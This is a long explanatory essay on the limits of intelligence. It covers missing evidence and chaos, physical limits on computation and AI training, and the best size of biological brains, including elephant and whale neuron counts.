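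The claim that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot is a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem. Even if it is true, it leaves much room for minds superior to ours. Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but a cleverer reasoner could still settle many individual cases that people cannot.

Missing evidence is a more ordinary limit. Dominitz and Manski give the example of an American election poll from May 2024 in which fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted responded. Of those who did, 54.4 per cent supported Donald Trump. If nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent. The width of that range equals the share of people who didn't respond, so contacting more people would not narrow it unless the response rate rose.

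The same gap exists whenever someone asks what would have happened otherwise. A doctor who gives a patient one drug can never observe how that patient would have done on another. Randomised trials avoid this problem for group averages, provided that patients take their assigned drug and don't drop out.

To narrow such a range, a reasoner needs a different kind of evidence or an extra assumption, and stronger assumptions are less credible. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI methods will beat people at finding credible assumptions, though they concede that a new form of intelligence might do something they can't imagine. Their arithmetic is better supported than this forecast. A better reasoner could not narrow the range from the same poll alone, but it might think of new evidence to collect, such as by tracking down a sample of the people who had not replied.

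Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow by a roughly constant factor in each period of time until the forecast is useless. Suppose the errors double every period. Measuring the starting point a trillion times more precisely would then extend the forecast by about 40 periods, because 40 doublings multiply an error by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

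If the errors double every two days, a trillion times more precision extends the forecast by about 80 days. A trillion trillion times more would extend it by about 160 days, and de Garis's largest ratio, 10³⁶, by about 240. The returns diminish because every two extra days require doubling the precision. That precision has to come from instruments, since more compute can't supply it. Someone who now measures positions to a millimetre would have to measure them to roughly the width of a proton to gain the first 80 days.

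An agent that can act on the system often doesn't need a long forecast. A broom balanced on a fingertip is unstable in the same way, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. Nobody can predict which way it would fall a minute from now, but many people can keep it upright for a minute by watching it and moving their hand. A more intelligent machine might control chaotic systems that people can't, even if it couldn't predict them much further ahead.

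### Would greater minds differ in kind?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares minds to computers. Once a computer can run every possible program, a better one can only be faster or have more memory. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds that can create explanations, and that people can add speed and memory to their own minds with paper and machines. He regards the idea that some truths make sense only to higher beings as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

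The best reply is that being able to do something in principle can be of little use in practice. With enough paper and time, a patient clerk could carry out every calculation of a large AI model by hand and still might have no idea why the answer was right. Legg's theorem raises a related doubt. A simple predictor fails to learn some simple sequences even when it runs on a universal computer, which can run every program, so universality in computing does not guarantee universality in learning. Deutsch's defenders can answer that people aren't fixed programs and keep inventing new methods, but someone still has to hold a new method in mind long enough to understand it.

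*What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (Wolfram, 2025) examines that capacity. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who builds software for mathematics, argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Such processes always contain some regularities that allow shortcuts, and brains survive by finding them. A concept such as "rock" is one of these shortcuts, because it lets a person ignore almost every detail of a particular stone.

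A bigger brain could use more of these shortcuts at once. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can already form millions of internal concepts, most of which have no name. People can keep about five to seven items in mind at once, and a brain that held more could follow more deeply nested sentences. It could also know enough fields to spot analogies that no single person could. Wolfram points out that people learned to fly helicopters but couldn't fly quadcopters, which have four rotors, until computers took over most of the control, because there were too many things to adjust at once. He compares a person listening to a much larger mind with a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

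In Wolfram's view, intelligence has no maximum, because there are infinitely many shortcuts and no finite brain can find them all. But he expects that a language with more words would take longer to learn and might be more rigid, and that a brain that weighed more data would probably decide more slowly.

Wolfram himself gives the strongest argument against a difference in kind. In his experience, most higher abstractions do not feel "structurally different" once he understands them, and the same patterns of reasoning apply to new objects. The idea of a computer that can run any program came very late in history, but it is now quite easy to explain. If most discoveries are like that, larger minds would make them first and people could then understand them. Combinators, a system of logic about a century old, may be an exception. They are still almost impenetrable to most people, and Wolfram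 suspects that they are beyond anything that works like a brain, whatever its size. All this is one scientist's introspection and some loose comparisons between species, so it is weak evidence either way.

AI systems may soon provide better evidence. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts are in a formal language, so a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. Deutsch's view will gain support if mathematicians can learn the ideas behind such proofs, as students learn those of earlier mathematicians, but the comparison with the dog will look more apt if nobody can understand some of the proofs after years of study.

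## How much thinking does physics allow?

AIXI can work through every possible future only because its definition ignores the resources this would take. Any real machine needs energy and space, gives off heat, and takes time to send signals between its parts. Physicists can quantify these constraints without knowing how the machine works.

### Heat, speed, memory and distance

Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer can give off when it erases one bit:

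$$E = kT \ln 2$$

*T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, reflects the two values a bit can have. In a warm room at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, would be enough for about 350 billion billion erasures.

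The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) where the heat comes from. In an isolated physical system, two different states never merge into one. When a circuit sets a bit to 0 regardless of its previous value, the information about that value must therefore go somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An operation that loses no information, such as turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has no minimum heat output.

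Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a physical system with average energy *E* needs a certain minimum time to change into a clearly distinguishable state. It follows that

$$\text{operations per second} \leq \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations a second. The computer only has to contain this energy and need not use it up. Dividing the energy among more circuits doesn't raise the total, because each circuit then runs more slowly.

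Lloyd applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's *E* = *mc*², which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that speed, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd says its memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion". In ordinary matter, nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of the particles. If each atomic nucleus stored a bit and ordinary electromagnetic forces did the switching, Lloyd's figure would fall to about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

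A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity lowers the ultimate laptop's limit by a factor of a thousand when its parts work in parallel, and by a factor of a billion when they work one after another. The figure for ordinary matter falls by at most a factor of ten.

So far, physics supports de Garis. His hand-held device has 10²⁴ atoms that each switch 10¹⁵ times a second, and Lloyd assumes the same rate for each nucleus.

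The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram inside a ball ten centimetres across, that is about 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd estimates that his laptop would store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each nucleus would store about 10²⁵. The bound does mean that no machine of finite size and energy can have unlimited memory. This is a true ceiling, but de Garis's asteroid, with its 10⁴⁰ bits, is nowhere near it.

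Finally, no signal can travel faster than light, so a message takes at least *t* = *d*/*c* to cover a distance *d*. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. Engineers call this delay latency, and it matters a great deal for large machines.

### What a brain does in a second

To compare these limits with a brain, we need an estimate of the brain's own compute. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He counts floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on two numbers. In the method he gives most weight, he multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

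Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose work software can already do. One image-recognition program needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second to classify ten pictures a second, which is about as fast as people recognise them. Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex does similar work, and how much bigger the program would have to be to see as well as a person. His guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain. Scaling up from models of the retina gives between 10¹² and 10²⁰.

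Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit (*kT* ln 2), gives a rough upper bound on how much a brain can compute. A brain uses about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Strictly, this doesn't limit computation, since some operations erase nothing. But the brain shows no sign of saving energy this way. A single pulse from a neuron in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times *kT* as heat.

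Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match a brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 per cent. De Garis's figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ bits a second, is close to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, although bits and operations are different units.

### The power bill for an artilect

Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a machine at room temperature erases just one bit per operation. Landauer's formula then gives the minimum power for each of de Garis's multiples.

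| Multiple of one brain | Operations a second | Minimum power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion (10¹²) | 10²⁷ | 3 megawatts | One large wind turbine |
| A trillion trillion (10²⁴) | 10³⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁸ watts | About 16 times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| A trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) | 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ watts | About 7,500 Suns |

Every row depends on how many operations a second the brain performs, which is uncertain. If the brain performs 10¹³, the largest machine would need the power of about 75 Suns, and if it performs 10¹⁷, the machine would need about 750,000. At the low estimate, the middle machine would need a sixth of Earth's sunlight. Across the whole range, the trillionfold machine remains possible and the largest one remains impractical.

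One erased bit per operation is a generous assumption. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient ordinary circuits for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers erase 8*n*² bits, which is 128 for 4-bit numbers. At 128 erased bits per operation, the trillionfold machine would need about 370 megawatts.

The heat also has to escape. A surface at room temperature radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so the trillion-trillionfold machine would need about twelve times the surface area of the Earth to cool itself. This is a particular problem for de Garis's solid block, because a block of the same shape but ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume producing heat and only a hundred times the surface to lose it.

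All this computing may also achieve less than we would expect. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied his limits to the whole universe, and Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, quotes the result as at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began. Özkural asks what a learner could discover with that many operations just by trying out possible programs. Each extra bit in a program's length doubles the number of candidates, so the search could be sure of finding only patterns whose shortest description is up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text. A trillion times more compute would add 40 bits. Özkural proposes learning step by step, as people do, so that each discovery shortens the search for the next.

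### Colder machines and reversible ones

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a machine at 30 kelvin could erase bits with a tenth of the energy it needs at room temperature. Refrigerating the machine on Earth would not achieve this saving, because even an ideal refrigerator would use all the saved energy to pump the heat out into a warm room. The machine would need cold surroundings, such as deep space, where the temperature of about 2.7 kelvin would reduce the energy needed roughly a hundredfold. Even there, the largest machine in the table would need dozens of Suns to power it.

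Cold surfaces also radiate heat slowly. At a tenth of the temperature, each square metre sheds only a ten-thousandth of the heat, so a machine that uses a tenth as much energy, and therefore produces a tenth as much heat, needs a thousand times the surface area.

Reversible computing could save much more energy. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes it as the only way around Landauer's limit. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any computation without erasing anything, and de Garis's plan relies on this. Carlsmith's sources expect the extra running time and circuitry to be manageable. In principle, reversible computing could reduce the figures in the power column almost to zero.

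Reversible hardware is hard to build because its circuits have to recover nearly all the energy they use for each step, and so far they can do this only by working slowly. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, told Carlsmith that this trade-off is the field's biggest challenge. In an earlier interview, he said the devices required would make today's look as crude as "chiseling stone tablets".

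Errors still generate heat, because correcting an error means erasing it. De Garis's hand-held device makes 10³⁹ switches a second. If it can get rid of ten watts at room temperature, Landauer's formula implies that it can make at most one error in about 3 × 10¹⁷ switches. Lloyd calculated that his ultimate laptop, even with only one error in ten billion operations, would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He concludes that such machines would have to run well below their maximum speed.

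Physics therefore does not rule out de Garis's largest multiples, but they depend on a technology that barely exists.

### How far today's chips have to go

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) studies the technology behind nearly all current chips, using the example of Nvidia's H100, then one of the leading chips for AI. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 250 million times the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's limit. An ordinary circuit can't close that whole gap, because even an efficient design erases about 2,000 bits when it multiplies two 16-bit numbers. But the H100 still uses more than 100,000 times the energy needed to erase those 2,000 bits at Landauer's limit.

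Much of the energy a computer uses goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across a chip and 5,000 for fetching one bit from the main memory (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Smaller transistors use less energy, but a wire of a given length takes about as much energy to charge as it did fifteen years ago. Transistors also need 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably.

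Allowing for all this, Ho and colleagues estimate an even chance that conventional chips will stop improving after about another 200-fold gain in efficiency. They put the uncertainty at a factor of about five in either direction. Chips have recently doubled in efficiency every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years at that pace.

With H100 chips, the trillionfold machine would need about 700 terawatts (trillions of watts), more than thirty times all the power that humanity uses. A trillion human brains would need about 20 terawatts. Conventional chips at their estimated limit would need about 3.4 terawatts, close to the world's average electricity output. So the smallest of de Garis's multiples is just about conceivable with familiar technology, but running it on the 3 megawatts in the table would take quite different technology.

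### A machine too large to think as one

A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a human brain, according to an essay by the astronomer Gregory Laughlin in Nautilus. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so an asteroid that wide would take as long as a brain to pass a message from one side to the other, even with signals moving at light speed. De Garis counts on signals a million times faster than those of nerves, but the asteroid is more than a million times as wide as a brain, which cancels the advantage. A machine could pass messages across itself a million times faster than a brain only if it were no more than about 30 centimetres wide.

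At de Garis's switching speed, every atom in the asteroid could switch a trillion times while one message crossed it, so almost all the asteroid's computing would have to use nearby information.

Lloyd measures this by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time one bit takes to change. For his ultimate laptop, which is only ten centimetres wide, the ratio is about ten billion. Such a machine is good at work that splits into many separate pieces, but much less useful when each step depends on the one before. By Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, if 1 per cent of a job has to happen in sequence, adding processors can never make the job more than 100 times faster.

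Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. Laughlin estimates that a signal could cross a human brain about two trillion times in a lifetime. In a brain as wide as Neptune's orbit, one crossing would take more than eight hours, and two trillion would take about two billion years.

Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Laughlin writes that 10,000 or so messages could have crossed it since it formed, but with an age of 13 billion years, the number is nearer 130,000. Signals cross a human brain that many times in about two minutes. If a galaxy-sized mind needed all its parts for each thought, as a person may when weighing a decision, it would by now have had the equivalent of about two minutes of human thinking time.

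Designers of a very large machine could accept this slowness or divide the machine into smaller minds that think quickly and exchange messages. An asteroid-sized machine divided this way would be more like a civilisation than a person, so Hutter's doubts about ant colonies and societies apply to it.

Making the machine smaller would also shorten the time signals take to cross it. Lloyd considers the extreme case, in which a kilogram of matter collapses into a black hole with a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres. A signal could get around it in roughly the time of one operation, so all its bits could take part in every step. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute, and this one would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

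A mind that has to consult all its parts at every step therefore has a best size, whatever it is made of. Beyond that size, the delay from adding parts outweighs the benefit. The best size depends on the task, and there may be none for work that splits up easily.

### The same delay in AI training

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy accepts that physical limits to intelligence exist but suggests they may be too far away to matter in practice. This fairly describes the Bekenstein bound and Lloyd's limit of 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Latency is a much closer limit, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024).

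Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, but some of the work has to happen in order. Each of the model's layers needs the output of the layer before it. The chips also have to process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters before they can begin the next batch. Larger batches would mean fewer adjustments, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves each one.

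Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the largest model that anyone could train in three months with an unlimited number of chips. They assume a model with 100 blocks of layers, each of which needs four multiplications in sequence per update. Starting a multiplication and sharing its result takes at least nine microseconds (millionths of a second), however small the calculation is. An update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows at most about two billion updates in three months.

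With four million tokens (short pieces of text) in each batch, the model could be trained on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so the model could have about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Adding chips could not raise this limit, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the "latency wall".

Efficiency starts to fall long before a calculation reaches the wall. When engineers divide a calculation among more chips, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to exchange, just as a small cube has more surface for its volume than a large one. With H100 chips, some hardware starts to sit idle at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That threshold would rise to about 5 × 10³¹ if engineers cut all delays tenfold and linked every chip at the speed then possible only within a group of eight.

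Better algorithms might do more. If batch size can grow with model size as fast as one study by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests, the threshold rises to about 3 × 10³³. Using fewer, wider layers would also help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that small changes in their assumptions can shift these results by a factor of ten or a hundred.

AI developers have come closer to the threshold since 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. The threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ is 40 times higher, so at that pace a training run would reach it around the end of 2027. Companies now disclose little about their newest models, and some undisclosed runs may already be larger than Grok 4's.

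Data centers are on a similar schedule. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projects that one Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so three months at that site would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations.

Developers have also found ways to work despite distance and delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each trained across several clusters of chips. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by around 2029. Longer runs raise the latency wall because four times as many updates allow a model four times as large to train on four times as much text. This multiplies the total computation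 by 16, to about 3 × 10³² operations.

Developers may run out of money before they reach the physical limit. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations on H100 chips would have cost over a trillion dollars.

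## Is there a best size for a brain made of neurons?

Signal delay limits brains at much smaller sizes than machines, because nerve signals are slow. Cochrane and colleagues put the speed of a typical insulated fibre in the brain at about 10 metres a second, so a signal needs at least a hundredth of a second to cross a human brain, about as long as a single nerve pulse lasts. A bigger brain has longer delays, and every way of shortening them uses more energy, takes up more space or reduces accuracy.

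### The price of more neurons

The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight, but it uses 20 per cent of the calories a resting adult burns. In a newborn the share is 65 per cent. According to Douglas Fox's survey in Scientific American, communication takes 80 per cent of the energy used in the human cortex. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* reports that the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion, and it must eat for about eight hours a day. People need much less time, perhaps because cooked food yields more calories.

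Getting rid of heat is a smaller problem, because blood carries it away. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that blood vessels fill about a fourteenth of the human brain and that this share doubles whenever the brain's width doubles. After three doublings, blood vessels would fill slightly more than half of the brain. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, agrees that heat and energy supply alone are unlikely to limit the human brain until it is at least ten times its present size. A person with a brain that large would still need to find enough food to fuel it.

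Thicker fibres could shorten the delays in a bigger brain, but they use more energy and take up more space. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Fox that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. The wider fibre also takes up four times the space. If every fibre in a brain doubled in width, and the brain's volume grew to match, the brain would be about 1.6 times as wide. Signals would then take longer to cross it than before, because they would travel only about 1.4 times as fast.

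Widening fibres helps more when they are insulated, because the speed of an insulated fibre rises roughly in proportion to its width. Doubling the width would double the speed of signals, but the brain would be four times as large and 1.6 times as wide, so the net gain in speed would be only about 25 per cent. Cochrane and colleagues arrive at the same figure, then cut it to 15 per cent to allow for the extra blood vessels.

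The corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the brain's left and right halves, has the same problem. In a larger brain, it would have to expand to keep the halves equally well connected, and its fibres would have to thicken to prevent extra delay. Fox writes that this growth would push the halves apart so quickly that any improvement would disappear.

Thinner fibres would save space and let neurons sit closer together, but below a certain width they misfire. Neurons make their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's outer membrane. Heat makes valves open at random, so a reliable pulse depends on many valves acting together, and a very thin fibre has too few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), one valve that opens by accident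 can set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer valves would be more reliable, but opening them would take more energy.

### Fewer long connections

A large brain can also save space by leaving out connections. Linking every unit directly to every other takes *U* × (*U* − 1) one-way connections for *U* units, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of connections. With fewer connections, a signal has to pass through more units, and each synapse delays it by about two milliseconds. Cochrane and colleagues compared three designs, each with 10¹⁵ synapses.

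| Connections per unit | Steps to reach any unit | Width of brain | Time spent at synapses | Time spent travelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human-like) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| All other units | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The human-like design is the fastest of the three because neither kind of delay dominates. The fully connected brain would be as long as a football pitch and would take ten seconds to react.

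Real brains also lose connections as they get larger. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) compared scans from 14 primate species in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*. They measured the cerebrum, the brain without the brainstem and cerebellum. Its volume varied 350-fold, from 2.6 cubic centimetres in the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, to 905 in humans. White matter made up 37 per cent of the galago's cerebrum and 48 per cent of the human one.

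Even this larger share is not enough to keep the cortex equally well connected. If a brain doubled in width without changing shape, it would have four times as much cortical surface to connect and fibres twice as long, so it would need eight times as much white matter. Across the 14 species, however, eight times the white matter went with about five times the surface, so each patch of cortex in a larger brain has less wiring than it needs.

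To see which connections were missing, Ardesch and colleagues divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and traced the fibres between them with diffusion scans, which track how water moves along them. The galago had 52 per cent of all possible connections, while the great apes, including humans, had between 31 and 37 per cent. Connections longer than a fifth of the brain's length made up 63 per cent of the total in the galago, 59 per cent in chimpanzees and 40 per cent in humans. The corpus callosum was also smaller relative to the cortex in humans, where each square centimetre of its cross-section served 211 square centimetres of cortex, compared with 90 in the galago.

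Larger brains also had more tightly connected local clusters, and their left and right halves were less alike. Researchers have often taken this specialisation as a mark of intelligence, but the neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that it may simply be a way to cope with a shortage of long connections. If neurons that work together are neighbours, fewer messages have to travel far.

The trend is probably real in primates, but the individual figures are uncertain. Diffusion scans miss some fibres and show others that don't exist, and Ardesch and colleagues had only one animal for several species. The night monkey had a higher share of long connections (71 per cent) than the galago, even though its brain is larger. Hoofed mammals don't show the primates' disproportionate growth of white matter. *Connectomes*, a review of brain wiring in different species, also cites a comparison of 123 mammals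 in which those with fewer connections between the two halves of the brain had better connections within each half, so some of the loss may be a rearrangement.

Long connections seem to matter for thinking. Fox describes a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel, in which people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas had higher IQs. The same year, Edward Bullmore and his collaborators tested 29 people and found that those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. These are correlations among human brains, so they cannot show what would happen in a much larger brain. Some researchers separately link weak long-distance connections to mental disorder.

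### Two estimates of the best size

Hofman estimated a best size by extending the growth pattern of monkey and ape brains. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the short connections, grows almost in proportion to the volume of the whole brain, *V*. White matter grows faster. The space left for everything else, *R*, includes the cerebellum and the brainstem:

$$R = V - 0.503\,V^{0.985} - 0.063\,V^{1.241}$$

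The exponents are Hofman's, and the constants 0.503 and 0.063 are values that reproduce his results. All volumes are in cubic centimetres.

| Whole brain | Grey matter of the cortex | White matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (human) | 630 | 510 | 260 |
| 3,575 | 1,590 | 1,620 | 365 |
| 8,750 | 3,840 | 4,910 | 0 |

The space for everything else grows until the brain reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres, then shrinks to nothing at 8,750, so no primate brain of this design could exceed that size. Hofman concludes that processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the volume of a human brain, and that larger brains become less efficient.

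However, the calculation doesn't measure how well a brain thinks. Hofman assumes that if the cortex grew while the structures beneath it shrank, it would be worse at combining information, despite having more neurons. This is plausible because the cortex works closely with the cerebellum and other deeper structures, but nobody knows how large those structures would need to be to support a larger cortex. The estimate also assumes that bigger brains would keep the present design, though Hofman accepts that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve.

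The figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres is also less precise than it looks. Hofman gives the white-matter exponent as 1.241 ± 0.020. If the white matter of a 100-cubic-centimetre monkey brain stays fixed, changing the exponent by 0.020 moves the peak to about 2,500 or about 5,500 cubic centimetres. The top of the curve is also nearly flat, with *R* within about 3 per cent of its maximum between 2,800 and 4,400 cubic centimetres.

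Hofman describes another argument for a turning point in brain size, based on the folding of the cortex. Folding keeps fibres short, but all the fibres from a fold have to pass through the opening at its base. More folds mean narrower openings. John Prothero and John Sundsten calculated in 1984 that the total area of these openings is largest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortical surface keeps growing while the space for its connections shrinks.

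Cochrane and colleagues measured how much stored information a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time, varying the speed of the fibres and the number of connections. Performance peaks at about twice the present human volume but changes little over a wide range of sizes around it, and the human brain performs 20 to 30 per cent below the peak. Their model and Hofman's both put the peak at two to three times the present volume, although their conclusions sound very different. Cochrane and colleagues say that humans are near the limit because doubling the brain would gain so little, whereas Hofman emphasises the size at which growth stops helping.

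Cochrane and colleagues use some crude numbers in their model. They treat the brain as about 10 centimetres wide, but a sphere of that width holds only about 520 cubic centimetres. They also suppose that insulated fibres fill about 90 per cent of the brain, roughly twice the share that Ardesch and colleagues measured in the cerebrum. They point out that the plateau is flat enough for large errors to make little difference, but this also means that a wide range of sizes would be almost equally good. Simon Laughlin told Fox that he doubts the brain has a hard limit like the speed of light and thinks diminishing returns are more likely.

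### Elephants and whales

Several animals have brains larger than the best size Hofman proposed. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) examined the brain of an adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and contained 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figures.

Nearly all of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which held 251 billion. Its cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16.3 billion in humans. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but this elephant had 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process information from the trunk, or from the very deep calls that elephants use to communicate.

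The elephant's cortex has few neurons because they are large and far apart. A milligram of its grey matter holds about 3,700 neurons, compared with about 21,500 in a human. In most mammals, species with bigger brains have bigger neurons. Fox reports that a rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60 per cent more neurons, while a primate species with twice the brain mass has roughly twice as many. A rodent with 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

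By Hofman's formula, a primate brain as big as this elephant's would have about 350 cubic centimetres of tissue outside the cortex and its white matter. The elephant has more than 1,700 grams, roughly five times as much. This doesn't refute his estimate for primates, but it shows how much the estimated peak depends on the assumption that the brain's design stays the same. The elephant's brain divides its space differently and works at a size beyond the supposed peak.

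Whales are a harder case because researchers disagree about how many neurons they have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, studied ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which is most of the cortex. That is almost twice their figure for humans, and they concluded that the number of neurons cannot explain why people are more intelligent.

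Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014) had predicted far fewer neurons. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, they worked out how the number of neurons grows with brain size in whales' hoofed relatives, the group that includes cattle, pigs and giraffes. If whales followed the same rule, the cortex of a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion neurons.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on a whale with a 2.7-kilogram brain. The cerebellum had 54.2 billion neurons but the cortex had only 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion predicted by the rule for non-primate mammals. A primate cortex of the same weight would have about 36 billion. An earlier count of the cortex in the same species, using the same method as Mortensen and colleagues, had given 12.8 billion.

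Mortensen and colleagues cut thin slices from many parts of the cortex, counted the neurons inside small frames under a microscope, and scaled up the counts to the whole cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues instead ground up the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei were left, and stirred them into an even suspension. Then they counted the nuclei in small samples, using a stain that marks neurons.

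Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high figures on sampling too little tissue. Mortensen and colleagues counted only about 200 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. But counting 200 objects gives a random error of only about 7 per cent, and the estimates for all ten whales were between 29 and 46 billion. Random error therefore can't explain the difference between 3 billion and 37 billion. At least one of the methods must have a consistent error, perhaps in the choice of tissue or in the way it identifies neurons.

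The lower figures are more likely to be right, because they match an earlier prediction from other species and because the grinding method has agreed with careful slice counts in other animals. But the evidence comes from half the brain of one minke whale, with the results doubled. The total also depends on the stain. If it had missed 10 billion neurons, they would have been included in the cortex's count of 133 billion other cells, and the error would have been hard to notice. Counting the same whale brain by both methods would be the obvious test. Counts vary even for humans. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons.

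Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. An elephant's brain is three times the size of a human's and about ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, but according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, elephants are less able than chimpanzees to recognise themselves in a mirror or use tools. The number of cortical neurons fits this ranking better, since chimpanzees have 6 to 7 billion. By that measure, the minke whale would come between monkeys and great apes. If the high counts for pilot whales are correct, the number of neurons is a poor guide too.

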